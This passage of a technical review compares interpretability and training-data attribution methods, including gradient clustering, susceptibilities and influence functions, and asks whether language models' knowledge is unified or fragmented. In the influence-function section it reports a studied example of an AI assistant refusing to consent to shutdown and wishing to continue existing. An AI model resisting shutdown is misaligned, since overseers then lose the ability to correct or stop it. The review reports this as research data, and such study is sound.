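In the town of six intersections, suppose each street, the search procedure and each stored route has a single weight, and a trip's gradient is 1 for every weight it uses and 0 for the rest. In the map model, the trips from A to F and from C to D use four weights each and share two, so their cosine is 0.5 and their similarity is 0.67. In the route model, two different trips share no weights, so their cosine is 0 and their similarity is 0.5. As in an attribution matrix, almost all the predictions would overlap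 if the model's understanding were unified, and they would form isolated blocks if it were fragmented.

The method takes a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside its token tables. They chose predictions in which the model gave the right token a probability above 90%, and looked closely at the result of dividing these predictions into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters made sense. One consisted of predictions that continue a numbered sequence, with various numbers as the answers.

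Most clusters, though, contained predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues found that the predictions in such a cluster usually shared a reason as well as an answer. But the method itself favours single-token clusters, because the calculation of a gradient starts from the difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Two predictions of the same token therefore start with similar signals, whatever mechanism produced them. The predictions of a general mechanism with many possible answers, such as one that completes sentences with the right name, could end up in many clusters.

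The number of clusters isn't evidence either, because the researchers choose it. They tried many values and compared the cluster sizes with their theory. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the slope was about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two agree only weakly.

A deeper problem is that clustering puts each prediction in exactly one group, which assumes that each needs only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their measurements are evidence against it. When they compared models of different sizes, the error on most tokens fell at several sizes, not just one. If quanta exist, most predictions seem to use several. Sorting such predictions into separate groups hides whatever they share, as sorting the town's trips by street would hide the search procedure they all use.

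### Skills that build on other skills

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, drop the assumption of one skill per prediction. In their version, a prediction may need several quanta, and learning one can make another easier to learn. The time it takes to learn quantum $q$ is then roughly

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that need the quantum, and $\kappa_q$ measures how hard the quantum is to learn given what the network has already learned.

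They tested this on puzzles about strings of bits. The basic skill is to compute whether a hidden selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones (a result of 1) or an even number (a result of 0). In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own result with a result shared by all the tasks, and the answer was 0 only if both results were 1. A network that has learned only the task's own part can answer with certainty when that part is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its remaining uncertainty averages half a bit. On the task the researchers highlight, the error levelled off near this value, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared part.

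In a second experiment, which bears more directly on coherence, the researchers kept the functions the same and varied only how often questions in the data were about a composite result or the simpler result inside it. When composite questions were 1.1 times as common, the network learned the simpler results first, as it would if it built the composite results from them. When composite questions were five times as common, it learned most of the composite results before the simpler ones, apparently by direct shortcuts.

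This supports the view that coherence depends on the training data, because only the proportions of the questions changed. It also shows that more practice on a hard question can work against a unified solution. The evidence for shortcuts is indirect, however, because it comes from the order of learning and the shape of the error curves. Confirming that the model uses shortcuts would require ablating the parts that compute a simple result and checking whether it still gets the composite answers right.

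### The response to a shift in the data

Physicists study a material by applying a weak field and measuring the response. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) do something similar with neural networks in *Structural Inference*, using a small change in the data as the field. For example, if legal text became slightly more common in the training data, some attention heads should respond more than others. The researchers call the size of a head's response its susceptibility.

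The definition considers a cloud of networks with weights $w$ close to the trained ones, in which networks with lower error are more likely. The researchers mix a small share $h$ of new text $q'$ into the ordinary text $q$:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

This shifts the cloud. The susceptibility of component $C$ measures how quickly an average over the cloud changes:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C \rangle_h \Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \Delta L(w)\big]$$

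Here $\phi_C(w)$ is the rise in overall error when only the weights of $C$ move away from their trained values, and $\Delta L(w)$ is the error on the new text minus the error on ordinary text. The numbers $n$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the cloud is weighted towards low error. The second form is useful in practice because it can be computed from the original cloud alone, without retraining the network on the new mixture.

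To study a single token $y$ after a context $x$, the researchers replace $\Delta L$ with that token's error minus the average error:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

They estimate the covariance by taking many small training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the trained weights. Suppose three such steps change one head in ways that raise the overall error by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while the token's extra error is 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The two rise together, giving a susceptibility of −0.013. A score that is negative relative to other tokens' scores suggests that the head supports the prediction, because changes to the head that raise the overall error also raise this token's error. A relatively positive score suggests that the head works against the prediction.

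Each token has a profile with one score per head, and the profiles form a matrix like the one for component attributions. If the same heads contribute to two tokens in the same way, the two tokens' profiles should point in the same direction.

Baker and colleagues computed these profiles for a network with three million weights and two layers of attention heads. A single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. In this pattern, all the heads responded alike, with positive scores for word endings and negative scores for word beginnings. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the other heads from those in a known circuit that continues sequences seen earlier in the text. This separation appeared in all four training runs the researchers checked.

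Figures like 95% and 99% suggest unity, but they could also arise if some tokens are easy to disturb, so that their error rises whichever head changes. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between the scores and the change in a token's error after ablation, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A pattern's share of the variation is still a poor guide to its importance, since the circuit that researchers had already identified by other means showed up in less than 2% of the variation.

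### 510 clusters in a small model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a larger model with 14 million weights. They profiled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 text collections, including computer code, scientific papers and legal documents, for a total of 780,000 profiles.

Before comparing the profiles, the researchers subtracted each token's average response across the heads, which removes the part of the response that the heads share. This can make similar profiles look like opposites. Suppose two heads respond to one token with scores of 10 and 9, and to another with 9 and 10. The two profiles are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, but after the subtraction they become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in exactly opposite directions. The subtraction is reasonable for finding differences between tokens, but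 we can't use the resulting clusters to judge how much the tokens have in common.

Gordon and colleagues then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched the network of links for groups with low conductance, which is roughly

$$\text{conductance}(S) = \frac{\text{links that leave the group } S}{\text{all links of its members}}$$

A random group has a conductance near 1 because nearly all its links lead outside it. Repeated searches, each excluding the groups already examined, produced 510 clusters.

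Many clusters reflected what a token does in its context. Asterisks for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks for italics, and the opening bracket in f(x) was in a different cluster from the opening bracket in a list option such as (a). Other clusters combined different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fit over 90% of their tokens.

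The clusters also resemble the features that sparse autoencoders find. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature from Pythia-70M, meaning the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and had low activity on other clusters' tokens. The researchers caution against reading too much into the percentage, because a token belongs to only one cluster but usually activates several features, and because the features came from a different model, since none were available for Pythia-14M.

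To see whether the clusters were specific to one small model, Gordon and colleagues measured the same groups of tokens in larger Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. Conductance stayed well below 1 in all of them. When they repeated the search for clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. This doesn't show that larger models are more unified, because the estimates are harder to make in a model with more weights, distances between longer profiles are noisier, and a model that responds to more patterns at once may have blurrier clusters.

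### Structure in the model or in the text

A map of 510 clear clusters looks like a picture of fragmentation. Gordon and colleagues' own theory suggests a different reading. They write a token's profile as a sum over pairs of patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the text:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly a pair of patterns accounts for token $y$ after context $x$, and it depends only on the text. The response $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ depends on the model but not on the token, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. A cluster forms when many tokens follow the same strong pattern and the model responds to it. Clear clusters therefore require a structured dataset and a model that has learned to tell the dataset's patterns apart, which is the second mark of coherence. For example,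 any good model of this text must treat a multiplication sign differently from a mark for italics.

Even a model with a single map of the town could produce clusters, since trips along the same street share a component. The number of clusters is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a single map, and the matches with another model's features may arise only because both models learned from the same kind of text.

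Clusters would be evidence of fragmentation if they separated cases that are equivalent in every relevant respect. Possible examples are multiplication signs, which appear in two clusters, and closing quotation marks, which appear in several. But the contexts may differ in some relevant way, or the search may have split one natural group because it removes tokens as it goes. To test this, a researcher could swap part of the computation between two of these tokens from different clusters, as others did with the prompts about Dallas and Oakland.

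The profiles can also make different mechanisms look alike. They have one score per attention head and none for MLP blocks or neurons, so two mechanisms that differ only in their neurons could end up in the same cluster.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

The third method asks which training documents contributed to an answer. An influence function estimates what would happen if a document became slightly more important in training, without retraining the model. For a document $z$ and a quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of the answer, the influence is

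$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

The first factor is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and the last is the gradient of the document's error, both with respect to the weights $\theta$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training error, or how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Its inverse gives less weight to changes that would disturb many other predictions. Without $H$, the score would be an ordinary product of gradients, so this method is closely related to gradient clustering. It is also related to susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues point out that a statistical version of influence functions is a special case of their method, in which the error on a test example replaces a component.

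$H$ has one row and one column for each of the model's weights, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that made the method practical for models with up to 52 billion weights. They considered only the weights in the MLP blocks and searched only part of the training data.

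Their best-known finding is that as models grow, the influence of a training passage depends less on shared wording and more on meaning. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and expresses a wish to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages shared few words with the answer. In one, a spaceship's computer called Hal asks its crew to stay, and in another, a man in the desert struggles to survive.

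The larger model also drew more on related text in other languages. We would expect this if the model used the same structure for cases that look different on the surface, but documents can share a theme even if the model has no single consistent mechanism for them. Influence was usually spread over many documents, so typical answers didn't come from memorising a few passages.

One finding is evidence against a single coherent understanding. A document had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost to zero. This agrees with the failures that Berglund and colleagues found in models trained on "A is B" and asked about B.

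Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change near the finished weights, so Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a new circuit. This also limits their use for testing coherence, because a document that helped the model form a general rule early in training could score near zero once the model had learned the rule.

### Facts and procedures

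Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same approach to compare factual and mathematical questions in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they chose 40 questions of each kind. The mathematical ones covered two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. They then scored five million training documents for their influence on each complete answer, including the working.

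When two questions came from the same mathematical task, a document that influenced one answer tended to have a similar influence on the other. This held in three of the four combinations of task and model, and the effect was strongest for questions about slopes. For most slope questions, several of the 100 most influential documents contained a procedure for calculating a slope, in code or in mathematics. For factual questions, the documents that influenced the answers mostly differed from one question to the next.

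The 500 most influential documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They almost never included the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after the researchers adjusted for how much information each answer contained. The researchers conclude that the models apply learned procedures instead of retrieving stored solutions.

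The drop from 55% to 30% fits the finding that larger models rely on more abstract material. This support is weak, though, because only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models. The researchers also chose the factual questions so that each model got half of its questions wrong.

The shared influence is good evidence for the third mark of coherence, that one mechanism handles cases of the same kind, but it only shows reuse when the numbers change within one type of problem. The researchers don't claim that the models transfer a procedure from one type of problem to another, although they found that code was over-represented among the influential documents for all the mathematical tasks.

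Similar wording may explain part of the result. An influence score is a linear function of the answer's gradient, so every document has nearly the same influence on two answers with nearly the same gradient. Questions about slopes are much more alike in layout and phrasing than a question about Mount Everest and one about a novelist. But the combination without the strong correlation presumably had a common format too, so format can't be the whole explanation.

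Even a model with a perfectly unified knowledge of geography would have to learn the height of Mount Everest from documents that mention it, so the factual result doesn't show that a model's knowledge is fragmented either.

### Twelve ways to score a document

Both studies rely on one method of attribution, and newer work shows how much the choice matters. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2025 version of influence functions that avoids the curvature matrix altogether. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods of four kinds:

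| Kind of method | Number | What makes a document score highly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 4 | Its gradient is similar to the test example's |
| Internal states | 3 | It produces similar activations or attention in the model |
| Embeddings | 2 | A separate model judges its meaning to be similar |
| Shared words | 3 | It uses the same words |

They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on each of five datasets and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 documents. Methods of different kinds agreed very little, and the level of agreement varied only slightly across models and datasets. Even methods of the same kind often ranked the full set of documents differently, except for the two based on embeddings.

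An easier test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods of the same kind were consistently right more than 75% of the time. Among pairs that mixed kinds, only shared words and embeddings exceeded 65%.

The easier test may overstate the agreement. It converts one method's scores into predictions by fitting a separate number for each test example, and this number can be negative. A method that ranked all the documents in the opposite order would therefore count as a perfect predictor. Without ties, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of either 0.5 or −0.5. Schoenegger and Roth report good predictions but a negligible rank correlation between simple gradient methods and one that corrects for curvature. They conclude that the methods agree on the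 relative importance of documents, but the arithmetic suggests that positive and negative correlations on different test examples cancel out. If so, the methods sometimes disagree about which documents helped and which did harm.

Disagreement between kinds of method doesn't show that influence functions are wrong. Counting shared words doesn't measure how a document changed the weights, and Schoenegger and Roth chose not to test which method was most accurate. They also studied a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, so their figures may not apply to a model's original training. But a claim that a model learned something from a particular document is unsafe if it relies on only one method. They warn that someone could try several methods and report the one that gives the answer they want.

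A contrast between two groups of questions, like the one Ruis and colleagues found, is less fragile than a list of documents because it could hold under a different method even if the top documents changed. They also tested their scores directly in a separate experiment, by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity.

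Still, the comparison of methods gives reason to worry about format. When Schoenegger and Roth read the documents that gradient methods treated as similar, they often found the same layout or the same way of breaking a problem into steps. In mathematics, some matches depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. A stricter test of learned procedures would use questions that require the same calculation but share no format, such as finding a slope from a word problem, a table and a piece of code. If the same documents influenced all three answers, the common factor would much more likely be the procedure.
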